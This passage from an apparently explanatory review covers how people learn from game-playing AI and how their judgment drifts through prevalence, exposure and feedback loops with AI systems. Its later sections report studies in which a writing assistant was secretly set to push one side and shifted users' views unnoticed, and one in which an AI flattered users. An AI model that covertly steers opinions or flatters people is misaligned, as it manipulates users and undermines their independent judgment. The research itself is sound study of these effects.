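| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). The journal version gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, but its counts imply about 9. The earlier version gives a final score of 44%, which would fit 7 of 16.

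Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern of gains and losses would have a standard error of at least about 0.3 by the usual formula. The average would still be more than two standard errors above zero, so the improvement is probably not just luck, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

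Even if the improvement was not luck, it may not be the kind of learning that Schut and colleagues were looking for. They had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. A player who got all 12 puzzles wrong at first might have realised that the natural move was usually wrong and started looking for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for players who routinely look for unobvious moves. They call their result a proof of concept.

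Scoring is another difficulty, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. A player could score higher by getting better at predicting AlphaZero without getting better at chess. The score may also miss some learning. According to the earlier version of Schut and colleagues' paper, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

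One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the black king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move creates a weakness that later allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four afterwards.

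On another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's queen move "useful" and explained what it achieved, but said the pawn advance it prepared was "not natural". A player can evidently see the reasons for a plan before it feels right. The teaching failed for another concept, which involves playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle for this concept before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues could not fully describe their concepts in words, so the players had only examples to learn from.

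### A strategy that outlived the machines

Professional Go players still train with Go programs every day, so nobody can tell how much of their improvement would last without the programs. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) removed the machines in the experiment they report in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, which let them test whether people keep what they learn from machines.

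In one experiment, 1,155 paid participants looked for routes through small networks. Each participant made ten moves, and each move changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only the losing moves led to the part of the network with the 400-point rewards. People tend to avoid losses, so they rarely discover this strategy. The machine players learned by trial and error, and practised on 1,000 networks in the five minutes people took to complete six.

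Brinkmann and colleagues randomly assigned participants to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half the populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later players were human. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched and copied the chosen player's moves, and later had to solve new networks on their own, where a memorised route would not help.

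Among the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that began with machines, humans in the next generation learned the strategy. It lasted through every later generation in 9 of these populations and died out in the other 6. People in the populations that began with machines outscored those in the human-only populations by about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from the machines, and by about 229 points in the last generation. The advantage may have shrunk over the generations, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

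Many people could also describe the strategy. When asked about their approach, about 30% to 50% in each generation wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. Almost nobody in the human-only populations wrote this, except in the one population that discovered the strategy on its own. People did not see descriptions from earlier generations, so they were not repeating instructions. Stating the rule and applying it to a new network takes more understanding than copying a route. Those who did not describe the strategy may have understood it without saying so, or may never have learned it.

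Machine ancestors were assigned at random, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Go or chess results. But the task is much simpler. Its main lesson can be stated in one sentence, whereas even the researchers who extracted the chess concepts had trouble describing them.

### Three conditions for lasting influence

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine permanently changes how people solve problems only if its strategy meets three conditions. The strategy must be hard for people to discover, or they would not need the machine. People must be able to learn it and pass it on. It must also be visibly better than what they already do, so that they choose to learn it.

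AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the paper's example of a system that fails the second condition. It outperforms people, but its discoveries have not yet given scientists new intuitions, so they still use it as a tool.

Brinkmann and colleagues used a simulation, also with five generations of eight agents, to explore when machines make a lasting difference. Each agent followed a random strategy, a short-sighted one or the best one. Machine agents discovered the best strategy at 1,000 times the human rate. They varied how hard the best strategy was to discover and to pass on, and whether learners copied the most successful agent or one chosen at random. Machines made a lasting difference only when the best strategy was hard for humans to discover but machines could still find it, and when it was not too hard to pass on. The benefit of machines disappeared when learners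 copied at random.

A group can keep a skill that most individuals fail to learn, provided that people can tell whom to copy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one of eight players knows a strategy, and anyone who copies that player has a 30% chance of learning it. If all eight learners in the next generation copy that player, the chance that none of them learns it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. If they choose teachers at random, each has a one-in-eight chance of picking that player, and the chance that none learns the strategy rises to about 74%.

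Participants in the experiment could see scores, and 90% of the first learners in the mixed populations chose to learn from a machine. AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol gave professional Go players a similarly public reason to study its moves. The experiment's scores reflected real success, but this kind of learning depends on the advantage people can see, so a misleading scoreboard could presumably spread a bad strategy in the same way. Where there is no score, people have to decide what looks better by the standards they already hold, and neither the experiment nor the simulation covers that case.

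### What winning can settle

The network task has the strongest independent check, because its rules determine the points. The chess study has the weakest, because it counts agreement with AlphaZero. The quality score in Go falls between them. KataGo's evaluations are credible because a program that uses them beats people, but professionals practise with similar programs. If those programs share an error with KataGo and players learn it, the quality score may rise even though their play has not improved.

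KataGo's estimates also describe what would happen if a very strong program played on from the position, whereas professionals play against other people. Schut and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that a chess grandmaster may choose a slightly inferior move because it makes a human opponent more likely to go wrong. A Go professional who did the same could win more games while scoring lower on Shin and colleagues' measure. Professionals in 2021 very likely played the opening better than those in 2015, but that conclusion still depends on a program's estimates of hypothetical games.

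None of these measures show whether Go has become richer or more beautiful. In Cerioli and colleagues' results, random moves produce more strategic tension than professional play for most of the game, and complete beginners produce even more, so strategic tension doesn't seem to measure richness. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but there were only four of them, and researchers had selected the puzzles they judged. A higher win rate also wouldn't address Lee Sedol's objection to copying moves from an answer key.

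## How exposure shifts standards without better understanding

Researchers could ask whether Go professionals' judgment had improved or only changed, because Go has a score. There is no such score for pictures, essays or ethical decisions, and people's standards for them can change even when they have learned nothing new. Sometimes the mix of examples people have recently seen changes what they consider acceptable. Familiarity can also make people like something more, and people who have grown used to one level of novelty may want a higher one.

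The evidence for these effects comes from studies that used coloured dots, faces, research proposals, paintings and poems. None of them tested people watching an open-ended AI system.

### When bad cases become rare

In 2018, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues reported seven experiments on how the mix of examples affects judgment (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*). In the first, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, each for half a second, and decided whether each one was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, that share stayed at 50% for 200 trials, fell in steps over the next 150 and remained at 6% for the last 650. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while those who saw a steady mix answered much as they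 had at the start.

The same thing happened with more serious judgments. In one experiment, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to see more of the neutral ones as threats. In another, 84 students played members of an ethics board and ruled on 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students then rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

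When unethical proposals became rare, the students' idea of "unethical" widened, so they became stricter about borderline cases. Levari and colleagues tested the opposite change with coloured dots, in an experiment with 22 students. Those who saw the share of blue dots rise from 6% to 50% became less likely to call a dot blue, compared with those who saw a steady mix. If ethical judgment works the same way, a reviewer who sees more and more unethical proposals will become more lenient about borderline ones. Sheth and colleagues' warning that deceptive practices might come to seem normal concerns this second case, which these experiments tested only with colour.

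A shift in standards in either direction partly hides changes in the material being judged. Suppose a system produces 100 research proposals, of which 30 are unethical and 30 are borderline. A reviewer rejects all the unethical ones and a third of the borderline ones, 40 in total. The system then improves, so that only 5 of the next 100 are unethical, while 30 are still borderline. By her original standard, she would reject 15. But if she now rejects two thirds of the borderline proposals, she rejects 25, and the system seems to have improved less than it has. Levari and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may keep people who work on a social problem from noticing their own success.

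The ethics experiment used a fixed scale based on the average ratings of a panel of 356 people recruited online, none of whom had gone through the changing sequence. The panel rated the borderline proposals no worse at the end than at the beginning, and the students had read nothing that gave them a reason to reject more proposals. Their change of standard is therefore a fairly clear case of drift.

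Changing a standard is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run short, but a police officer shouldn't start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

### Warnings, instructions and money

In several of the dot experiments, Levari and colleagues tested whether people could resist the shift. They told some students in advance that blue dots would become less common. They told others to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again, and offered some of that group a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The shift still appeared in every case.

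| What people judged | People in the experiment | Share of target items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | 50% to 6% | 12.5 |
| Dots, with a warning | 39 | 50% to 6% | 21.7 |
| Dots, with no instruction to be consistent | 91 (with the next two rows) | 50% to 6% | 22.0 |
| Dots, told to be consistent | | 50% to 6% | 27.8 |
| Dots, told to be consistent and offered money | | 50% to 6% | 15.3 |
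| Dots, gradual fall | 37 (with the next row) | 50% to 6% | 15.9 |
| Dots, sudden fall | | 50% to 6% | 15.3 |
| Dots, rising share | 22 | 6% to 50% | −8.1 |
| Faces | 48 | 50% to 6% | 4.8 |
| Research proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% | 5.1 |

Each coefficient compares people whose mix changed with people whose mix stayed the same. It measures the difference between the two groups in how the link between an item's place on the scale and people's answers changed over the session. All the coefficients are statistically significant, but they don't show how many more dots people called blue, and those for faces and proposals are not on the same scale as those for dots. The plotted answers are easier to interpret. The early and late curves almost coincide for people whose mix stayed the same, but for the others they separate in the middle of the range, where the dots are ambiguous.

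People do shift "even when paid to resist", as the common summary says, but the incentive seems to have reduced the shift. Students offered money, though only a chance of winning $10, had a coefficient about 30% lower than those who got no instruction. Students told to be consistent but offered no money had a larger coefficient. Perhaps wanting to be consistent helps little when people can't remember exactly where they drew the line.

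Whether the share of blue dots fell gradually or suddenly made no detectable difference. The gradual fall took only 150 trials, so it is a weak test of a much slower pace. Still, the result gives no reason to think that slowing a system down would protect its observers' standards.

### Judging by position among recent examples

One explanation is that the students' concept of blue never changed, and the ambiguous dots simply looked bluer beside so many purple ones. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, makes this precise. It assumes that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the lowest and highest they have seen, and partly by its rank among them:

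score = w × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1) / (n − 1)

Here x is the item's actual value, n is the number of items the person has in mind, and w is the weight given to the range. Ranks count up from the lowest item.

Suppose w is 0.5, blueness is measured on an arbitrary scale, and a person calls a dot blue if its score is above 0.5. The dot being judged has a blueness of 40.

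| Blueness of the 11 dots in mind | Range part | Rank part | Score of the dot at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45, then 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45, then 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With an even mix, the person calls the dot "not blue". When most of the dots are purple, the same dot ranks ninth out of eleven instead of fifth, and the person calls it "blue". In the last row, the one remaining blue dot is far bluer than before. This widens the range and lowers the score again, so the person goes back to "not blue".

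The last row illustrates the idea behind a later paper by Levari, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022). According to Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Levari widened the rare category's range as its members became less common, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, and the shift shrank or disappeared. This is good support for the theory, because a simple tendency to look harder for whatever has become rare would not obviously depend on how extreme the remaining examples are.

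Other theories also fit the basic result. Mühlbauer's *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reproduced the colour effect in two experiments. Both range-frequency theory and a model in which people keep adjusting their decision threshold could predict the effect's size and how it developed over time. Mühlbauer also asked people how similar colours were, without mentioning categories. Their answers still depended on whether the colours were evenly mixed or 90% came from one category, which suggests that the mix affects more than which label people choose.

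When a reviewer decides which artifacts a system keeps, her judgments can shift because her concept has widened or only because an artifact looks different beside its neighbours. The decision is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the neighbours are the cause, showing her a balanced set of older examples may be enough to restore her earlier judgments.

### What happens when people learn the right answer

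Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss a larger share of weapons or tumours when these are rare, which is the opposite of the problem Levari and colleagues' students had. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the difference depended on whether people found out if their answers were right.

They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people, each of whom did the task with and without feedback. In both versions, the share of blue dots fell abruptly from 50% to 10% after 200 trials, then stayed there for another 400. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as the Harvard students had done. With feedback after every answer, they called fewer dots blue, and sometimes said that unmistakably blue dots were not blue. In both versions, people's threshold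 for calling a dot blue changed, while their ability to tell the colours apart hardly did.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can keep track of. Without feedback, a person notices that she is pressing "not blue" more and more often. She may suspect that she has become too strict and compensate by saying "blue" more readily. With feedback, she notices her mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most of these mistakes are purple dots that she called blue, so she becomes more cautious about saying "blue".

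A second experiment with 48 people used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours. Feedback again made people more cautious. Without feedback, people widened the category only if they did that version first. Those who had just done the version with feedback kept their more cautious standard, which suggests that the effect of feedback can last for a while. The experiment doesn't show how long, because the two versions followed each other directly.

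Go professionals who train with a program can get an evaluation of every move, which is close to the feedback in these experiments, but a judge of illustrations gets no comparable feedback. If Lyu and colleagues' results carry over, the judge's standard can shift with the mix of pictures she sees, while the program's corrections push the Go player's standard toward the program's evaluations.

An outside check protects a field from one kind of shift in standards but exposes it to another, because feedback moved standards in the opposite direction. For example, a programmer who reviews code that nearly always passes its tests might learn from the results that most of her objections are unfounded, and then start to let real errors through.

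The source of the feedback also matters. Lyu and colleagues divided the colours at an arbitrary midpoint and treated everything on one side as blue. Their corrections taught people to follow that division, and would have taught them a different one just as well. Unlike a win at Go, an editor's approval of an illustration passes on the editor's own standard, including any drift in it.

Feedback on every answer is rarely possible in real work because, as Lyu and colleagues note, anyone who had all the right answers would not need a person to do the task. They suggest including some cases with known answers, or training people on a balanced set first. They also say the effects of delayed or partial feedback are still unknown.

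### Replications, failures and individual differences

Lyu and colleagues reproduced the colour effect, as did Mühlbauer, and other researchers reproduced it with abstract shapes. There is less evidence for judgments that matter socially.

Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reported on an experiment in which young women judged whether computer-generated female bodies were overweight. As thin bodies became more common, the women judged more of the average ones to be overweight. Dolan described this as evidence that overrepresenting thin bodies can produce "dramatic changes" in what people consider normal.

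Clearer Thinking, an organisation that replicates recently published psychology experiments, repeated this one in 2024 with 201 women and did not find the effect. The coefficient was 0.53, against 3.85 in the original, and was not statistically significant. But Clearer Thinking does not consider its result strong evidence against the effect, because it had copied a weakness in the original design. The experiment classed many average bodies as "overweight", so they became rare along with the heavier ones. In the last 200 trials, a participant in the changing group had about a one-in-three chance of seeing a particular average body at least once.

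In the original experiment, the changing group judged that body "overweight" 25% of the time, compared with 10% for the steady group. In the repeat, the figures were 16% and 11%. Both differences go in the expected direction, but the 16% comes from only 51 judgments, so it is very weak evidence. The original had 419 participants, which probably explains why it detected an effect that the smaller repeat missed.

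The researchers in the original experiment also expected the women's judgments of their own bodies to change, but found no support for this. A person can apparently change how she sorts pictures on a screen without changing a related judgment that matters to her.

Albrecht and Spektor argue that the effect may depend on the subject and on what people already believe about it. They cite work in which young men's judgments shifted when muscular bodies became more common, but not when thin ones did. They also trained a small neural network on a series of numbers in which one category became rare. The network shifted the opposite way from people who get no feedback, recognising every item in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. This comparison is not quite fair, since the network learned from correct labels. Its errors look more like those Lyu and colleagues' participants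 made when they got feedback.

People also differ in how far their standards shift. Devine, Neumann and colleagues, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, found that older adults shifted less than younger ones when judging both colours and ethics. Older adults may not have judged more carefully, because a computer model showed that part of the difference came from their tendency to repeat earlier answers. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, tested 81 people with rounded and bumpy shapes. Those who were more confident before the mix of shapes changed made fewer false identifications of the rare shape afterwards. In both studies, a steady standard could come from good judgment or from stubbornness, so an overseer who picked only reviewers whose standards never shifted might also be picking the slowest to learn.

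### How familiarity changes liking

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, made-up Chinese characters and photographs of strangers' faces, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. People gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect, because the repeated showings gave people no information about the quality of what they saw. One common explanation is that people take in familiar things more easily and mistake that ease for a quality of the things themselves.

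James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, used the effect to ask why some Impressionist paintings became famous. In a 2003 study, he paired paintings from Gustave Caillebotte's collection with similar works by the same artists. He estimated how often people might have seen each painting by counting its appearances in books in the university's libraries. Adults tended to prefer the painting that had appeared more often, but children did not.

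That pattern could arise simply because publishers choose better paintings. To test this, Cutting briefly showed the paintings to students during a lecture course, without any teaching about art, and showed the less famous ones more often. The usual preference for the more famous paintings disappeared. A few seconds of exposure had been enough to offset whatever advantage the famous works had.

Repeated exposure can make people like a picture less, so a judge of illustrations who spends a month with glossy pictures may not grow fond of them. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin and colleagues tested whether the quality of the pictures matters. They adapted Cutting's method to compare paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics generally dismiss, with works by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students saw a Kinkade,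 the less they liked it, while their liking for Millais did not fall in the same way.

In Meskin and colleagues' interpretation, repeated viewing gives people a chance to see what is wrong with a bad painting. If so, exposure sharpened the students' discernment, and the change was broadening. The students would still want the same things from a painting, but would now see that Kinkade's work doesn't provide them.

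There are other possible explanations. Kinkade's paintings resemble one another, so the students may have tired of cottages. People who mildly dislike something at first might also dislike it more each time they see it, whatever its quality. The ratings can't separate these explanations because the students did not have to give reasons. Someone who had learned to see faults should be able to point them out and find the same faults in an unfamiliar painting by another artist, while someone who was only tired of Kinkade could not.

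The experiment also compared only one painter whom critics admire with one whom they don't, so it can't show that quality in general makes the difference. But it does rule out the simplest worry about exposure, that people come to like whatever they are shown. An observer who sees a lot of a system's work may have good reasons for coming to like it less.

### Growing used to novelty

People also stop responding to things that no longer surprise them, which psychologists call habituation. The psychologist Colin Martindale based a theory of art history on it in *The Clockwork Muse* (1990). He argued that audiences get used to the current level of novelty and intensity, so each generation of artists has to go further than the last to get the same response. Within a style, artists do this by using stranger and more dreamlike associations. When they can't take a style any further, they move to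 a new one and the process starts again.

His main evidence came from computer analysis of several centuries of poetry. He counted types of words and measured how varied and unpredictable the language was. In British poetry, unpredictability increased over the long run, while dreamlike content rose and fell in waves that he linked to changes of style. He reported similar trends in other arts.

The texts show that poetry changed, but not that boredom was the cause. Vocabulary, the number of published poets and the range of people who read them, among other things, grew over the same centuries, and any of these could have made poetry more varied. Artists may also seek novelty to distinguish themselves from rivals, even if their audience would be happy with more of the same. A computer's count of unusual word combinations also may not match what readers of the time found surprising. Martindale's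 theory is a plausible explanation of a long trend, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the claim tested in the dot experiments.

In the step-by-step model, the illustration judge's standard moved because the system kept showing her the glossiest picture she would accept. With habituation, the pressure would come from her, because she would find anything less glossy dull and ask for more gloss. Even a system with no tendency of its own could then produce glossier and glossier pictures by giving her what she wants.

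The demand for novelty may not always keep growing. In Go, professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then settled down. Players who need to win can't keep choosing stranger moves just because the old ones bore them. Habituation probably has more influence where success depends only on the audience's interest.

### From dots to open-ended systems

The colours in Levari and colleagues' experiments came from a fixed range, and seeing more of them taught the students nothing useful. Such a series is not open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition. The results therefore show cleanly that people's standards can shift without learning, but this also limits how far the results apply to open-ended systems. People who watch an open-ended system usually learn something from it, which could either correct the shift or make it harder to notice.

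An open-ended system also keeps producing things outside the range its observers have already seen, which most of these experiments avoided. Range-frequency theory suggests that a handful of striking artifacts could therefore make older ones seem tame. Suppose the glossiest picture so far scores 100 and the mattest scores 0. A picture at 80 lies 0.8 of the way up the range, but once the system has produced one at 200, the same picture lies only 0.4 of the way up. It would then look moderate even to a judge who had seen very few extreme pictures. This is an inference from the theory, and Levari's experiment on range supports only the general idea that range matters.

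The effects may also work against each other. As glossy pictures become common, range-frequency theory predicts that fewer of them will look too glossy, and the mere exposure effect suggests that the judge will like them more. Habituation predicts that she will eventually find them dull, and the Kinkade result suggests that she may come to dislike them if they are bad. Each effect has some support separately, but the experiments don't show which would be strongest over months of exposure to thousands of artifacts, so we can't predict from them how fast, or even in which direction, her taste would move.

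It is also unclear how long any shift in a reviewer's standard would last. The students judged dots and proposals in a single session, and Albrecht and Spektor consider it an open question whether such changes last or depend on what people have just seen. If the changes fade overnight, the reviewer could reset her standard by taking a break or looking through a balanced set of old examples. If they accumulate from day to day, as they do in the model's standards equation, neither would help much.

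## What repeated exchange with AI systems does to judgment

Unlike the dots, proposals and paintings in those experiments, an AI system can respond to people. It can learn from their judgments and return them in altered form, which may change how people judge the next time. Several recent experiments tested this kind of exchange, most of them in a single session.

### How a model enlarged a small bias

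Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, started from a small bias. Fifty people saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified about 65% of them as sad. The same kind of classifier, trained on the correct answers, was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the larger bias came from training on people's answers.

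Two further tests suggest why the bias grew. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on correct answers but switched 3% of them towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it called every group sad. If the faces give no clue to the answer, always answering "sad" is the most accurate strategy. People's real answers fell between these extremes, since they were correct only 63% of the time. Judgments of taste are probably noisier, so a model that learns from them might exaggerate a small leaning even more, though Glickman and Sharot did not test this.

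Another 50 people then did the task alongside the classifier. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, the share among their first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Because they gave those answers before seeing the classifier's, they had learned to see the faces, or at least to report them, as the classifier did, rather than just copying an answer on the screen.

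### Why people gave way to the machine

Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the classifier. This second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, calling 54.8% of them sad, which was close to the first group's bias. People who then saw the second group's answers did not become more biased over time. In two more versions of the experiment, the researchers misled people about whose answers they were seeing.

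| Whose answers people saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | How often they gave way when the other answer differed | "More sad" among their own first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Classifier | 32.7% | 50.7%, rising to 61.4% |
| Classifier | Person | 16.8% | 50.5%, rising to 55.3% |
| Person | Classifier | 31.8% | 49.0%, rising to 54.6% |
| Person | Person | 11.3% | 51.5% on average, with no trend |

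People deferred to the source roughly two or three times as often when it was called an AI. The source's answers also mattered. The classifier was more biased than the people it replaced and probably more consistent, and consistency makes a bias easier to learn.

People did not become more biased than their source in any of the four versions. They reached 61% when the source was a classifier at 65%, and 55% when it was other people at 55%. The amplification therefore happened in the model, and people adopted part or all of the resulting bias. Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but in this experiment they ran the loop only once and did not train a new model on the last group's answers. Whether the bias would keep growing depends on how much a second model would exaggerate it.

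### The same learning from an accurate system

In a second task, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots that travelled to the right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One was always correct, another overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and the third was correct on average but very noisy. People gave their own estimate before seeing the program's.

People's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points after they worked with the biased program, while their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. In follow-up experiments with 50 people each, those who worked only with the biased program overestimated by 5.0 points, and those who worked only with the accurate one reduced their error by 3.6 points. Both effects grew over five blocks of trials. The noisy program, whose answers were as far off on average as the biased one's, produced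 no clear change.

People seem to have learned in much the same way from the accurate and the biased programs. The accurate program led to something like broadening, because people became better at applying a standard they already had. The biased program led them into error, though trusting it would have been reasonable if it had been better at the task. People could not easily tell which was happening to them. They said the accurate program had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally.

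Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. One hundred people chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then chose again after briefly seeing the generated pictures. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward, while a comparison group who saw abstract patterns went from 28% to 27%. The task has no definite right answer, and participants may have taken the pictures as information about real managers, although nothing in the pictures supported that inference.

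### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant can influence people while they are still forming an opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds had an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

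People who wrote with an AI assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. When surveyed afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect on attitudes was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

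In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how this happens. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so the numbers are not an independent replication. Suggestions appeared within a second or two, often before writers had worked out what they thought. Writers then considered whether they agreed and, if so, tended to keep the suggestion and add examples from their own lives. One writer had planned to write about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

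These writers felt in control because they could reject any suggestion. Each decision may have followed the writer's own standard, but the assistant determined which ideas the writer had to decide on. Similarly, a person who approves a system's artifacts one at a time can keep her standard fixed while the overall result leans towards whatever the system tends to offer. Rejecting a suggestion did not remove its influence either, since some writers spent their essays arguing against points the assistant had raised.

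Researchers at Cornell University have since tested autocomplete on other issues, including the death penalty. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position even if they used none of its text. Telling people before or after the task that the AI was biased did not prevent the shift, much as warnings had not stopped students from changing what they called blue. The article does not give the size of these effects, so they may have been too small to matter for most people.

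Writing can itself persuade the writer. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), people who wrote or debated from a political perspective shifted their stated positions, and a smaller shift remained after about four weeks. People who accept an assistant's sentences might persuade themselves in the same way, but that cannot fully explain the shift among people who read the suggestions, accepted none of them and wrote something else.

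### How long the changes last

The 2023 experiment measured attitudes only once, just after the task, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effects they found last. The best long-term evidence comes from a study of persuasive conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after an AI system or a skilled human had tried to change their minds in a single conversation. The AI system's average effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero.

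The changes look more durable in studies with shorter follow-ups. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changed moral judgments were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people returned for the second test. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that people scored higher on intellectual humility, roughly a readiness to accept that one may be wrong, after a reflective conversation with an AI system. The gain was just as large 14 days later, but two weeks is too short to tell whether it would fade like the effects on opinions.

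Even with a longer follow-up, the estimate of how much of an effect lasts depends on the comparison group. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), one group's advantage over people who had talked to a neutral AI system shrank by 15.8 points over two months. About 62% of that decline came from changes in the comparison group, so the first group lost far less than the shrinking difference alone would suggest.

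None of these results shows what happens when people keep using a system. Continued use could renew a shift before it fades. Suppose each conversation adds 1 point to a shift and 20% of the total fades before the next. The shift would grow toward 5 points, where the 1 point lost between conversations equals the 1 point gained in each. It would stay there as long as the conversations continued, so a shift that would fade within months after one conversation could last for years.

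The closest test so far, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), ran for three weeks and assigned 1,400 American adults to have 12 conversations about personal problems with an AI system that flattered them, challenged them or stayed neutral, or to have none. The effect in the title is a change in how people experience other people. Participants may have begun to compare their friends with a companion that always agreed, which would change their standard without improving their understanding of friendship. They might also have noticed real faults in their friends' advice.

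### Shared words and narrower topics

A small change in each person can add up if millions of people use the same few systems. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft or refine text, and notes that such text tends to use particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns.

The evidence that these habits have entered speech is weaker. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, claims that phrases from chatbots and predictive text, such as "sounds good", increasingly appear in daily conversation. People said "sounds good" long before chatbots existed, so this example proves little without a count showing that they now say it more often. A better test would measure whether words that AI systems overuse became more common in unscripted speech after the systems became popular, compared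 with similar words that the systems don't overuse. Even a clear rise would only show that people had picked up vocabulary, which need not change what they consider good. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits formed with language models spread further as people adapt to one another, so they would also reach people who never use the systems.

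Some evidence suggests that people who write with AI can be pleased with their own work while their writing as a group becomes less varied. One person in Bhat and colleagues' interviews called the assistant's prose "very superior". But in the 1,291 sessions, people who wrote with either assistant covered a narrower range of topics than those who wrote alone. This finding is based on a two-dimensional map of their sentences, which is suggestive but imprecise. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises earlier research in which AI suggestions pulled writing towards Western norms and led Indian authors to describe their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

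An assistant may improve each writer's essay while reducing the variety of subjects across the group. If 100 people would have written about 20 different local festivals, but an assistant makes every essay more fluent and steers them all to the same five, each writer has a better essay but readers lose 15 subjects. Only someone who compares the essays would see the loss. The narrowing depends on everyone using the same assistant. In the social media experiment, the favourable and critical assistants led their users to different topics, so a population that used both would keep more variety than either group alone.

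### The lock-in hypothesis

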